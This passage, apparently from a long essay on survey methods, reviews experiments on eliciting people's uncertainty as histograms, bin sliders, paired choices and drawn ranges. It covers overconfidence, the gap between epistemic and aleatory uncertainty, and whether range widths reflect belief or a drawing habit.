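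To remove the difference in measurement, Hu and Simmons asked everyone the same questions about confidence. Participants predicted the results of sports games or the preferences of other respondents. Some of them also built a histogram, either before or after making the prediction. Everyone then rated their confidence from 1 to 9 and gave the probability that the prediction was right, which usually meant within a few points of the truth. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on it. These results come from four of the studies:

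| What people predicted | Predictions within 5 points of the truth | Average stated probability, no histogram | Average stated probability, with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football scores (Study 2) | 38% | 59% | 63% |
| Preferences (Study 3) | 23% | 47% | 51% |
| Preferences (Study 4) | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Basketball scores (Study 9) | 34% | 57% | 62% |

People were overconfident with or without a histogram, and building one usually made this slightly worse. Hu and Simmons compared the two groups on 46 predictions, and those who built a histogram were more overconfident on the great majority. The few exceptions were all in Study 4, and none was statistically significant. Ticking the possible bins without assigning probabilities didn't consistently change confidence, so the increase seems to come from assigning probabilities. People typically put most of the probability near their own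 prediction, and may then have taken the histogram as a sign that they were right.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than you might expect from the number of studies. The increase in betting was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117). Another study found slightly lower confidence ratings after a histogram, but Hu and Simmons reported it only in the supplement because they thought its wording had confused people. In two exploratory studies, they asked the same people about their confidence before and after the histogram. Most gave the same answer both times, and about as many became less confident as became more confident. However, some people may have repeated their first answer to look consistent.

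The studies provide no evidence that building a histogram makes people less sure of their best guess, so it is hard to read the wider ranges in the earlier experiments as a sign of greater doubt. A person can put most of the probability close to her guess, become more confident in it, and still produce a wide 90% range because of the small amounts she puts farther away.

Study 2 also tested whether the width of people's ranges predicted their willingness to bet that their prediction was within five points of the truth. That willingness should depend heavily on how widely a person's belief is spread, so people with narrower ranges should be more willing to bet. The correlations were in the expected direction but very weak, at −0.05 for the width of a stated 90% range and −0.11 for the width of a range taken from a histogram. People's ratings of their own confidence had a correlation of 0.28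 with willingness to bet. Attitudes to risk weaken any such correlation, but they apply equally to the confidence ratings.

### Choosing the closer of two numbers

Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, asked participants to choose between pairs of numbers instead of giving a range. Each screen showed 100 to 300 circles. Software picked two numbers at random between 0 and 400, and participants chose the one they thought was closer to the number of circles and gave their confidence in the choice, from 50 to 100%. They made ten such choices for each screen.

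Suppose a man chooses 135 over 150 with 100% confidence. The software rules out everything above 142.5, the midpoint. If he then chooses 105 over 130 with 75% confidence, the software rules nothing out, but adds three times as much weight below 117.5 as above it. After ten choices, the remaining values form his range, and the software fits a beta distribution to the accumulated weights.

These ranges contained the true number 91% of the time. When the same 36 people stated a minimum and a maximum in one of three other ways, their ranges contained it only 24 to 29% of the time.

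The size of this advantage is misleading. In a later analysis of 31 of the participants, *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018) reports that the ranges from choices averaged 264 circles wide, compared with 72 to 84 for the stated ranges. Someone who always answered "68 to 332", which is also 264 wide, would be right every time without looking at the screen. The width also depends on how readily a person claims to be certain. Someone cautious who never claims more than 99% certainty keeps the full range from 0 to 400, however well they judge the number of circles.

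The best guesses inferred from the choices had a correlation of 0.64 with the true number, while those from the stated ranges had correlations close to zero. But people can normally see that 300 circles are more than 100, so the near-zero correlations suggest that something went wrong with the stated ranges in this experiment. People also looked at each screen for longer when they had ten choices to make.

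The rule for calculating the best guess is also questionable. If someone is 70% confident that 200 is closer than 100, the 2018 version puts her best guess 70% of the way from 100 to 200, at 170. But her confidence in that choice depends on how sure she is of her best guess, as well as on where it lies. If her belief is a normal curve centred on 160, with a standard deviation of 6, she should be about 95% confident that 200 is closer, and the software would record her best guess as 195 instead of 160. Averaging over several pairs may cancel some of these errors.

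Welsh and Begg tested the method on factual questions and forecasts, and report that it greatly reduced overconfidence there too. For some of the factual questions, however, the software drew its first numbers from a range between zero and twice the true answer. This centered the range on the truth, which a researcher can't do without knowing the answer.

### When a range that misses is an accurate report

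Suppose two men each give 90% ranges for 100 quantities, and 45 of each man's ranges contain the true value. The first is 90% sure of every range, so his ranges report his beliefs accurately, but he is overconfident. The second is only 45% sure of each range, which matches how often he is right, but he gives narrow ranges because he doesn't like to sound vague. His ranges therefore misrepresent his beliefs. Both men get the same score, so poor calibration alone can't show that a range misrepresents what someone believes.

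Good calibration also doesn't show that a range accurately reports what a person believes. If the first man switches to bins and assigns probability to values he considers impossible, his ranges may contain the truth 90 times in 100. The error in his report would then cancel the error in his beliefs. This would help anyone who needs a good estimate, but it would give a researcher a less accurate picture of his beliefs than before.

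Welsh and colleagues make a similar distinction between how well an answer matches the world and how well it matches the person's beliefs. They note that calibration mainly measures the first, even when researchers want the second. Their data allow a rough separation of the two. In the simplest condition, people gave a minimum and a maximum, which taken literally should always contain the truth, and then said how confident they were in the range. Their average confidence was 76%, and 27% of the ranges contained the true number, which is 73 percentage points short of a perfect record. The doubt people expressed about their ranges accounts for about 24 of those points. The other 49 are the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy, which looks like real overconfidence unless the stated confidence also misrepresented what people believed.

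Comparing formats is more informative than comparing one format with the truth. An online essay co-written by Mandelkern describes a study in which 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a single range, and 57% of the time when they gave each end as a separate answer. Unless the people who gave separate answers happened to know more, the format must have changed either what they believed or how they reported it. The second result is closer to 80%, but this doesn't show that the second format records beliefs more accurately, because the result would also be closer if the format led people to give ranges wider than they thought necessary.

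## Tests that change how much people know

When people learn something useful about a quantity, they should become surer of it, and any distribution they report should usually get narrower. A researcher can test a tool by giving some people more information than others. The researcher doesn't need to know what anyone believed at the start, only which way their beliefs should have moved.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, describe three experiments of this kind, using bin sliders and single probabilities. They published a later version in *Management Science* (2024), with four experiments and the same main conclusion. Their view, summarized in the subtitle, is that people know they don't know but don't know what to do about it. If that is right, many reported distributions are narrower than the person's own doubts justify.

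### Two reasons to be unsure about a commuter

One of their questions is how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. Commutes differ, so even someone who had memorised the census figures couldn't be sure about this worker. Most people haven't seen those figures, so they also don't know how long a typical commute there is.

Psychologists call the variation in the world aleatory uncertainty and a person's own ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) illustrate the difference with the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. His presence there was mainly a matter of missing knowledge, while the raid's success was mainly a matter of chance. They argue that one judgement can involve both, as the question about the commuter does.

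Suppose a woman thinks that traffic in Philadelphia is equally likely to be light or heavy, and has a rough idea of what commutes would look like in each case:

| Commute in minutes | Share of workers if traffic is light | Share if traffic is heavy | Her credence for one random worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 25% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 15–29 | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |
| 30–44 | 20% | 45% | 32.5% |
| 45–59 | 7% | 15% | 11% |
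| 60 or more | 3% | 10% | 6.5% |

Either way, 45% of workers fall into a single category, but she doesn't know which one, so she shouldn't give any category more than a 32.5% chance. Her distribution for one worker has to be flatter than either of the two distributions it combines.

With bell curves, the rule is

*s*² = *v*² + *u*²,

where *v* is the standard deviation of commutes, *u* is the standard deviation of her belief about the average commute, and *s* is the standard deviation she should report for one worker. If *v* is 12 minutes and *u* is 9, then *s* is 15. Ignorance can only add to the width.

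This helps explain an odd earlier result in *Wide of the mark* (Moore, Carter and Yang, 2015). People's distributions for chance devices, such as a board on which a ball bounces off rows of pegs into a bin, were flatter than the real ones, yet their confidence intervals were too narrow. Soll and colleagues point out that both can be true, because a distribution in the wrong place has to be wider than the real one to be calibrated, and people hadn't widened theirs enough.

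### Measuring concentration

To compare distributions, Soll and colleagues measured how heavily a person concentrates probability in a few bins. The standard deviation was awkward because the end bins are open ("60 or more"), so they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. It is 0 when every bin has the same probability and 1 when a single bin has all of it. They call this measure concentration, but it isn't the same as the *k* of a beta curve.

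Their worked example is an imaginary judge who estimates the finishing time of a random runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon. The figures they give imply these distributions:

| Finishing time | Judge's probability | Actual share of runners |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 5% | 5.5% |
| 3:00–3:59 | 12% | 57.6% |
| 4:00–4:59 | 25% | 28.7% |
| 5:00–5:59 | 38% | 7.8% |
| 6 hours or more | 20% | 0.4% |

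To find the judge's concentration, start with the bin she thinks most likely and keep adding the next most likely. Her running totals are 38%, 63%, 83% and 95%. The final total is always 100%, so it drops out. The concentration is then

*G* = 2*A* − 1,

where *A* is the average of the running totals. Here *A* is 69.75%, which gives 0.395. The same calculation for the actual finishing times, starting with the bin that had the most runners, gives 0.689. Real runners were much more bunched together than she thought, so her distribution is too wide if its purpose is to describe the race.

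It is far too narrow as an expression of how much she knows, because she has the bins in the wrong order. Soll and colleagues show this by keeping her ranking but adding up the actual shares of runners. Only 7.8% of runners finished in her favourite bin and 36.5% in her top two. The running totals give a concentration of −0.121, which the researchers call the calibrated level. It is negative because her favourite bins held fewer runners, on average, than randomly chosen bins would have. Half the difference between her 0.395 and the calibrated −0.121 is 0.258, so her running totals were about 26 percentage points too high on average.

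A person can't report a concentration below zero, because the bins she considers most likely must hold at least an equal share of her probability. The calibrated level is therefore best read as an average over many people and questions. It shows how concentrated reports would have to be for confidence to match accuracy.

The measure also doesn't depend on where the bins are. Someone who puts 40% in each of two neighbouring bins gets the same score as someone who puts 40% in each of the two end bins, although the second person would need a far wider range. So concentration is related to width but can't replace it.

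### Better information, same shape

The 594 participants in Experiment 1, who were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, set bin sliders for questions about commutes, education, home prices, household incomes and daily high temperatures. Each question was about a randomly chosen city. About half the participants learned the true median, such as the median household income in Cleveland.

| Average concentration | Median not given | Median given |
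|---|---|---|
| People's reports | 0.437 | 0.433 |
| Real distributions | 0.403 | 0.406 |
| Calibrated level | 0.212 | 0.266 |

The median helped people place their bars more accurately, which raised the calibrated level by 0.054. Their reports should have become more concentrated by the same amount, but they didn't. The experiment was large enough to detect an increase of that size, which would have been about six times the standard error implied by the published statistics. Average overconfidence fell from about 11 percentage points to 8, but only because people's answers improved while their confidence stayed the same.

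The results did not support either of Soll and colleagues' two predictions. They expected people to make their distributions wider than the real ones to allow for ignorance, but not wide enough. They also expected people to narrow their distributions after learning the median.

The close average match between people's reports and the real distributions is partly luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Without the median, people's reports were much too concentrated for incomes (0.418, when the real figure was 0.282) and not concentrated enough for temperatures (0.514, when it was 0.600). The average match therefore does not show that people have an accurate sense of how much things vary.

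The participants may never have thought about their ignorance, since each of them either always got the median or never did. Experiment 2 made the difference more noticeable by changing what some people knew partway through. Its 672 participants answered three questions, then three more. One group learned the most common category for the first three questions, then read that they would no longer get this "helpful information". A second group got it only for the last three, a third always had it, and a fourth never did. The researchers also asked for people's "confidence" in each bin instead of its "chances", because people associate "confidence" with their own knowledge.

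None of this affected how concentrated people's reports were. Everyone's bars were slightly flatter in the second half, but by about the same amount whether they had gained information, lost it or neither (*p* = 0.49 for the difference between groups). The information again made people more accurate. In the second half, the gap between the reported and calibrated levels was 0.132 for those who knew the most common category and 0.220 for those who didn't. People seem to have arranged their bars in much the same shape wherever they thought the peak was.

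These two experiments alone don't show that the bars misrepresented anyone's belief. A person who doesn't realize how little she knows about Philadelphia would also produce the same hump with and without help.

### Asking about a single category

Experiment 3 tested whether people notice their ignorance at all. The 960 participants came from an online panel and had all passed a short maths test. Each question now had only five categories, and participants did not have to draw a distribution.

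Half of the participants picked the category they thought was most common. They then gave the chance that a randomly chosen person would be in it. The other half estimated the percentage of people in the most common category, "whichever category that happens to be". In the earlier example, the woman's answers would be 32.5% and 45%. In general,

E[*q*(*c*)] ≤ E[max *q*(*k*)],

where *q*(*k*) is the share of people in category *k*, *c* is the category she picked, and E is her average over all the possibilities she has in mind. The two sides are equal only if she is certain that she picked the most common category.

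On average, people gave a 41.0% chance for the category they had picked and estimated that the most common one held 42.4% of people. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). The categories they picked actually held 28.0% of people, while the most common ones held 41.0%. So people were nearly right, on average, about the size of the biggest category, but answered as if they were certain they had picked it. For commutes, they put the chance for their pick at 41% when the true figure was 26%.

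The researchers asked half of each group how confident they were that they had picked, or could pick, the most common category. Answering the question did not change the average estimates. Each step up the five-point confidence scale went with an increase of about 10 percentage points in the chance people gave for their chosen category, but only about 2 points in the estimated size of the biggest category.

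The main evidence that people sense their ignorance comes from those who were "not at all confident." They gave chances about 14 points lower than the shares estimated by equally unconfident people in the other group, which is the right direction. They were also the only people whose chances were well calibrated.

At the other end of the scale, though, among people who were "extremely confident", the chances were about 15 points higher than the estimated shares. That is too high to make sense, because the chance that a worker is in the category you picked can't be higher than the share you expect in the most common category, however sure you are. The researchers estimated these gaps from a straight line fitted across all five confidence levels, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

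Soll and colleagues suggest that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty instead of combining them properly. Suppose a man thinks that the biggest category holds 45% of workers, and that the category he picked holds 20% if it isn't the biggest. If he is 80% sure of his pick, he should give a chance of 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, or 40%, but averaging 80% and 45% gives 62.5%. If he is only 20% sure, he should answer 25%, but averaging gives 32.5%. With averaging, high confidence therefore pushes his answer above 45% when it should only bring it close to 45%, and low confidence lowers his answer too little.

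Earlier work makes this plausible. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 100% for events they see as knowable than for events they see as random. For events they see as partly knowable and partly random, their probabilities might fall somewhere in between.

If this account is right, a distribution can misrepresent what a person believes even when she enters exactly what she intended. She is unsure where to place it, and will say so if asked, but she doesn't realise that her doubt should make the distribution wider.

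### Did people misunderstand the question?

The participants may have answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers intended. Someone who sees bars for commute times might reasonably try to draw how she thinks commutes are distributed across Philadelphia. Her drawing needn't get wider just because she is unsure of it. The mistake would then be to treat the drawing as her belief about one worker's commute.

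Soll and colleagues took precautions against this. In the first two experiments, participants had to pass a quiz on the sliders, and about a third of those who started either failed the training or dropped out. But the quiz tested whether they understood that longer bars meant greater chances and that the bars didn't need to add up to 100. Someone could pass it and still draw the distribution for the city instead of their beliefs about the worker.

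The wording in Experiment 3 makes that reading harder, but it allows another. After picking a category, participants were asked for the chance that someone is in "the commuting time category that you chose", and some may have answered with the chance that they had chosen correctly. If some did, the average answer would mix confidence in the choice with the estimated size of the category, as the averaging account predicts. The researchers gave everyone three training questions and showed them the correct answers, but did not exclude people who got these questions wrong.

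In Experiment 3, different people estimated chances and shares, so the impossible results come from comparing groups. Asking each person for the share in the biggest category, the chance that she picked that category, and the chance that a random worker is in it would help show whether her own answers contradict one another.

The researchers also didn't assign people's confidence. A man who thinks that nearly everyone in Austin has a 20-minute commute will be sure of his pick and give it a high chance without averaging anything. If this explained the whole pattern, estimates of the biggest category's size should have risen as steeply with confidence as the chances people gave for their picks. They rose about a quarter as much, so this probably explains only part of the pattern.

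The payments in Soll and colleagues' experiments gave people little reason to think harder. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that ranges are hard to reward properly. For example, if a researcher pays people for having nine of their ten 90% ranges contain the truth, they can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss. Soll and colleagues' rule avoids this because an honest probability earns the most for each answer. But the penalty for a moderate error was tiny. Under the formula in Experiment 3, someone who answered 41% when the true figure was 28% lost about a third of a cent.

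None of these objections explains all the results. Confusion about the bars can't account for Experiment 3, which had no bars, and the possible confusion about "the category that you chose" doesn't arise with the sliders. Still, the evidence that people leave their ignorance out of their reports is stronger than the evidence about why they do. The open manuscript's summary says that people "do not know how to" include it. The published version says only that they don't include it properly, which is closer to what the experiments can show.

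### Doubt that never reaches the belief

A rival theory also predicts reports that are too narrow. Augenblick, Backus and colleagues (2025) propose in *Real and Assumed Information* that people pick one plausible model of a situation, reason correctly within it and ignore the possibility that another model is true. For example, the woman would assume light traffic and give a 45% chance of a commute between 15 and 29 minutes. Her report would match her belief, but she would have formed that belief wrongly, by ignoring the possibility of heavier traffic.

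Under this theory, thinking about another model usually makes people less sure. In one example, a person hears a report from one of two news sources but doesn't know which. One source is right 90% of the time and the other is useless. If he assumes he heard from the reliable source, he is 90% confident in the report. Once he considers that it may have been the useless one, his confidence should fall to 70%.

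The confidence question in Experiment 3 reminded people that they might have picked the wrong category, but their average estimates didn't change. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory. However, a general question about confidence may not bring a specific alternative to mind. Telling people to imagine that traffic is heavy would be a better test.

People may also have doubts that they don't act on. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, had participants estimate the value of a company when either of two models might be correct. When the models were complex, people completely ignored their uncertainty about which one was right when they acted, but their beliefs still reflected it. This is close to what Soll and colleagues describe. If setting a slider is like committing to an estimate, the setting could leave out doubts that people would report if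 asked directly.

### Would a drawn range do any better?

Bin sliders have their own biases, such as people's tendency to overfill the lowest bins. A person who sets ten sliders one by one may also never think about the overall width of the range, whereas someone who drags a single width control has to. Thinking about the width could make her more likely to consider how little she knows, but it doesn't help her work out how much wider to make the range.

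*Model uncertainty and overprecision (TAO-RRT)*, an entry that Augenblick (2024) and colleagues filed in a registry of planned experiments, describes a test with such a control. Participants see dots that represent a company's sales over time and predict sales at a later date. One slider sets the mean of the prediction and the other sets its spread. According to the analysis plan, *Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024), the correct variance is

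*σ*² × (1 + *x*²/Σ*xᵢ*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of the dots around the trend, *x* is the date of the prediction and the *xᵢ* are the dates of the dots. The 1 stands for the scatter of sales, and the fraction stands for ignorance of the trend.

Suppose a picture shows dots for months 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 5 around the trend. A prediction for month 11 should have a standard deviation of about 5.7, and one for month 20 about 7.1. If the researchers draw the true trend on the picture, both should be 5. The researchers can change how well people know the trend without changing the scatter, and can change the scatter while the trend is visible. They predict that the spread people report will closely follow the scatter but will depend much less, or not at all, on how well people know the trend.

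The plan also deals with input error more carefully than most studies do. The variance depends on the fourth power of the slider's position, so pushing the slider 10% too far increases the variance by 46%. The researchers therefore average the slider positions for each picture before converting them. They also show each person three of the pictures twice, to see how much the answers vary when the information stays the same. Data collection, planned for 600 people, ended in November 2024. The registry entry gives no results, but it mentions a pilot study in which the effects of scatter and ignorance differed by 16 standard errors, presumably in the predicted direction.

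The dementia experiment, in which Kim and colleagues gave people surveys of different sizes, already provides some evidence. After seeing a survey, most people reported a variance 10 to 50% larger than Bayes' rule prescribed, so they were less sure than they should have been. But excessive certainty was more common after a small survey than after a large one, which would happen if people adjusted their ranges too little for the amount of data. This evidence is indirect because the prescribed variance depends on each person's starting range, which may have been recorded badly.

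Unlike the answer to the commuter question, the answer to the dementia question should not include any variation. But the woman may still think about how much the percentage varies between centres and draw that instead of her uncertainty.

A researcher could check for this by asking half of the participants about the national percentage and the other half about one randomly chosen centre. The ranges for a single centre should be wider, because they have to cover differences between centres as well as uncertainty about the average. If both groups drew equally wide ranges, at least one group would be leaving out a source of uncertainty or including one that doesn't belong.

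## Tests of whether range width reflects uncertainty or a drawing habit

Two groups might also draw equally wide ranges because people tend to draw whatever width they are used to. Suppose a man always leaves the handles about 20 points apart on a 100-point scale. The software would record him as equally unsure about dementia rates and the share of his income that goes on rent.

A researcher can check whether a person draws the same width out of habit by repeating the questions some weeks later, by changing how much the person knows or how clear the questions are, and by comparing subjects the person knows well with subjects they don't. Someone with this habit would draw the same widths on the retest, but their widths wouldn't change with their information or the subject. A reliable width therefore isn't necessarily a measure of uncertainty.

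### Ranges drawn as ellipses

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, tested whether range widths respond to things that should change them. Forty people used a stylus to draw ellipses around parts of a scale on a touchscreen. They were told to draw a wider ellipse for a more uncertain, varied or vague answer.

In the easiest questions, people only had to copy ranges from a chart of pet lifespans, such as 8 to 12 years for a large dog. The correlation between printed and drawn widths averaged 0.89, and the typical error was about 6% of the scale. Input errors were therefore fairly small, at least when people knew exactly which range they wanted to draw.

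In the next part, participants saw five rows of seven marbles, some blue and some yellow, and drew one range for the number of blue marbles in each row. Six marbles in every row were hidden at first, then three, then none. In some sets the rows contained different numbers of blue marbles. Leaving out effects that could be due to chance, the widths roughly followed

*w* = 0.78*h* + 0.99*d* − 0.89*hd*,

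where *w* is the width as a share of the scale, *h* is the share of marbles hidden, and *d* is the visible difference between rows, also as a share of the scale.

A wide range can reflect either doubt or differences between rows. When marbles are hidden, only one number is right for a given row, and a wide range means the person is unsure which. When every marble is visible and the rows contain between two and five blue ones, a range from 2 to 5 means that all these values apply, and the person who drew it may have no doubts. In two of the six sets, the average range got wider as more marbles came into view, because the rows turned out to differ. Software that treated width as doubt would have wrongly recorded people as becoming less sure in those sets.

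Ellerby and colleagues conclude that people reported the differences between rows accurately but were overconfident about hidden marbles. With six marbles hidden and no visible difference between rows, the formula gives a range about 4.7 marbles wide, while a range of six would cover every possibility. But the narrower ranges may have been quite sensible, because nobody had asked people to cover every possibility. If each hidden marble is equally likely to be blue or yellow, as people's midpoints suggest they assumed, a range four marbles wide has a 97% chance of containing the number for any one row and an 85% chance of containing the numbers for all five.

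The last part of the questionnaire varied the wording and the pictures. People drew wider ranges for the temperature in England when the question didn't name a month. They also drew wider ranges when asked how well rare words such as "bellicose" described them, and even wider ones for invented words such as "brendacious". When they counted blue marbles, the average width was 2% of the scale if every marble was a solid colour and 21% if some were partly blue.

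However, people sometimes drew narrow ranges even when a question was ambiguous or used an invented word. One question asked what happens when a 10% recycling rate increases by 50%, which could mean that it rises to 15% or to 60%. Only a minority drew a range covering both. Most people seem to have settled on one reading without noticing the other, so they had no doubt about the meaning to express in their range. For the invented words, most people circled the whole scale, but some marked only its centre. On a range scale, marking only the centre means being sure that one is, for example, moderately brendacious. Ellerby and colleagues think these people answered as they would on an ordinary rating scale.

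The marble data also suggest that people have their own drawing habits. Everyone saw the same marbles, yet people's baseline widths differed with a standard deviation of 16.5% of the scale, or slightly more than one marble. These differences account for about 40% of the variation in width that the marbles don't explain. Some people may like wide ranges, and some may have interpreted the instructions differently, since these never specified how sure to be. Each person took part only once, so the experiment can't show whether the differences last.

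### Two traits, one width

*Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024) reports a study of 224 participants recruited at two German universities. They rated how well adjectives described them over the past year, and did so again six to eight weeks later. For half the adjectives, they marked a range on a slider with two handles. The position of the range was supposed to show how well the word fitted overall, and the width how much this varied between situations. A woman who is quiet at work but lively with friends might mark a range from 40 to 90 for "sociable".

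Some adjectives measured extraversion and others conscientiousness. The researchers estimated the following correlations with a statistical model that allows for random error in individual answers:

| Comparison | Position of the range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, first and second session | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conscientiousness, first and second session | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness, first session | 0.30 | 0.94 |
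| Extraversion and conscientiousness, second session | 0.31 | 0.96 |

The widths were reasonably stable, but they hardly distinguished between the traits. The width of a person's extraversion ranges predicted the width of their conscientiousness ranges on the same day better than it predicted the width of their extraversion ranges two months later. A general habit of drawing wide or narrow ranges explains this more easily than real variation in the traits does, because there's no obvious reason why someone whose sociability varies a lot should be almost certain to vary a lot in tidiness too.

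A rival explanation is that some people really are more changeable in everything they do. Kloft and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Baird, Le and Lucas that supports this idea, based on people's repeated reports of how they were behaving. But the correlations in that study were much weaker, and Kloft and colleagues doubt that general changeability alone could produce correlations as high as 0.94.

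They also tested whether each trait's width at the first session predicted its own width at the second after accounting for the other trait's earlier width, and for extraversion it did. They take this as evidence that the widths contain some information about particular traits, and suggest that people's drawing habits partly change from one occasion to the next. The evidence for conscientiousness is weaker. Its earlier width had an estimated effect of 0.26 on its later width, compared with 0.51 for the earlier width of extraversion, and either effect could be zero. I would not rely heavily on the result for either trait, because the effects of two almost identical predictors are very difficult to separate.

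Personality ratings are also an imperfect guide to how people answer factual questions. The width of a personality range is supposed to mean that all the values in it apply, while the width of the dementia range is supposed to mean that the woman doesn't know which value is right. Few people can recall how much their tidiness varied over a year, and a drawing habit may matter most when someone has little else to go on. People also know both of their own traits about equally well, but they may know a lot about house prices and nothing about dementia.

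### Different tasks, different widths

A later study, *Discriminant validity of interval response formats* (Kloft and Heck, 2024), used a wider mix of questions. Each person drew ranges for 92 items in seven tasks. According to *The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025), the tasks included rating personality, forecasting votes, estimating health risks, judging pictures and translating words such as "seldom" into probabilities.

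The two personality scales again shared a single pattern of widths. For the other tasks, a person's range widths were mostly correlated within a task but not across tasks. Someone who drew a wide range for one vote tended to do so for most votes, but not necessarily for health risks. Kloft and Heck found no strong general tendency to draw wide or narrow ranges across all the tasks, which is good evidence against the idea that people set the handles a fixed distance apart, such as 20 points, whatever the question.

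The grouping of range widths by person is weaker evidence that the widths measure uncertainty. A person who knows little about politics should draw wide ranges for every vote, but so would a person who habitually draws wide ranges when asked for a forecast. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give some participants recent polls for half of the votes and see whether their ranges narrow for those votes only.

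### Less room near the ends

A range centred on 50% can be up to 100 points wide, but one centred on 95% can't be wider than 10. Someone who is very unsure but thinks 95% is most likely could draw a range from 60 to 100%, which is centred on 80%. People with extreme answers will therefore tend to look more certain than people with moderate ones, even if they are equally unsure.

To allow for this, Kloft and colleagues (2024) used the Dirichlet dual response model, which treats a range as a way of dividing the scale into three parts: the space to its left, the range itself and the space to its right. The three shares have to add up to 100%, and the model describes how they vary together with a Dirichlet distribution, an extension of the beta distribution to more than two shares. On average, the parts have the proportions

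left : range : right = e^*L* : e^*W* : e^(−*L*).

*L* moves the range along the scale, and *W* combines how wide the person tends to draw ranges with how wide ranges for that question tend to be. With *W* at 0, the average range runs from 33 to 67 when *L* is 0 and from 87 to 98 when *L* is 2. The second range is about a third as wide as the first, but in the model all of the narrowing comes from the range's position and none from the person.

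The consensus model of Kloft and colleagues (2025) makes a similar adjustment, dividing the range's width by the square root of left × right, the proportions of the scale below and above the range. Two ranges that are both 10 points wide can therefore get different scores: 0.35 for 80 to 90% and 0.22 for 40 to 50%. The first counts as much as a 15-point range in the middle of the scale.

The researchers describe this adjustment as a pragmatic solution, not a theory of how people choose their ranges, and it can overcorrect. Suppose two people each have as much evidence as a survey of 82 residents would give them. Under a beta distribution, the person whose best guess is 50% has a 95% range of about 39 to 61%, and the person whose best guess is 5% has a range of about 2 to 12%. The second range should be narrower, because a survey of a given size gives a more precise estimate of how common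 a condition is when the condition is rare. But after the adjustment, the second person's width is about a third larger than the first's, so the second person looks less certain even though their evidence is equally good.

### Starting positions and the length of the scale

None of these studies varied where the handles start, how long the scale is or how much effort dragging takes, and Ellerby and colleagues leave the design of the scale to future research. These features could affect the ranges people give, because Zihlmann found that people's reports are pulled towards an uninformative default, and many of the workers in Crosetto and de Haan's copying task barely moved the curve they started with.

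Suppose the woman wants a range from 15% to 33%, but drags each handle only nine tenths of the way. If the handles start at 0% and 100%, she ends up with about 14% to 40%. If they both start at her best guess of 23%, she ends up with about 16% to 32%. The first range is about 60% wider than the second, although her belief and her impatience are the same. A researcher could measure this effect by starting the handles far apart for a random half of participants and close together for the rest. Having participants draw an ellipse avoids the problem because the scale starts out blank, though a small ellipse may still be easier to draw than a large one.

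Changing the scale's maximum directly tests for one drawing habit, filling a fixed share of the bar. Someone who habitually fills a fifth of it will draw a range 20 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100% and 10 points wide on a scale from 0 to 50%. If the range instead reflects a belief that fits on both scales, its width in points should stay the same. However, people may take the lower maximum as a hint that high values are unlikely. Showing the same scale at two sizes on the screen would avoid that hint and also test whether longer drags put people off.

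### Estimating a person's habit

A researcher who knows how wide a person's ranges usually are can try to correct for that tendency. In the consensus model, each adjusted width, on a logarithmic scale, is the sum of a width that the group shares for that question, the person's own tendency to go wider or narrower, and random error. In simulations, Kloft and colleagues (2025) found that estimating these tendencies well takes at least 20 questions. They generated the simulated answers from the model itself, so real answers may require more questions.

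This approach suits questions about what "often" means, where it is reasonable to assume a group shares one range. It is risky for factual questions. If a woman's ranges for health risks are wider than everyone else's, she may know less than they do, and shrinking her ranges to the group's usual width would remove the uncertainty the researcher wanted to measure.

Questions with a known amount of uncertainty avoid this problem. The study of probability words included three control items, "never", "always" and "fifty-fifty chance", for which the correct range is very narrow. Many of the 209 participants drew fairly wide ranges for "fifty-fifty chance". Such items can identify people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but they don't show what someone does when a wide range is appropriate.

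For that, a researcher needs control items with several levels of uncertainty. For example, the percentage of heads in a series of fair coin tosses has a 95% range about 40 points wide for 25 tosses, 20 points for 100 tosses and 10 points for 400. Suppose the woman draws ranges of 23, 13 and 8 points. Her widths then follow

drawn width = 3 + 0.5 × correct width.

Reversing this widens her 18-point range for dementia to 30 points, but also doubles any error she made in placing the handles. For someone whose widths barely change between the three items, the multiplier would be so large that the corrected width would be mostly noise, and the researcher would do better to discard the ranges. The consensus model can't detect this problem because it assigns each person a single tendency to draw wider or narrower and assumes that everyone's widths respond equally to the question.

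The correction also assumes that the woman draws ranges the same way for coins and dementia, which Kloft and Heck's results give some reason to doubt. Control items closer to the real question should work better. For example, she could see a survey of 20 residents of an imaginary country, five of whom have dementia, and draw a 95% range for the national percentage. If she considers every percentage equally likely before seeing the survey, her range should be about 11 to 47%.

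Even then, her range may be too narrow because she tends to draw narrow ranges or because she overestimates how much a small survey can tell her. Widening her dementia range would bring it closer to her belief in the first case but move it further away in the second. Her range for the coin tosses has the same ambiguity, but asking her how likely it is to contain the result would help to resolve it. Her 13-point range for 100 tosses has about an 80% chance of containing the result. If she says 80%, she understands the coins and draws narrower ranges than the software assumes. If she says 95%, the range probably matches what she believes, and the software should not adjust its width.

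## Surveys of people who do not work with probabilities

Asking a person how likely her range is to contain the answer helps only if she can reply with a meaningful probability. Surveys often need to reach people who left school early or never went. Designers often recommend visual formats for them, reasoning that someone who can't say "30%" may still be able to show it. Such a format might make answers more accurate, but it can easily persuade more people to answer without doing so.

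### Ten beans and a plate

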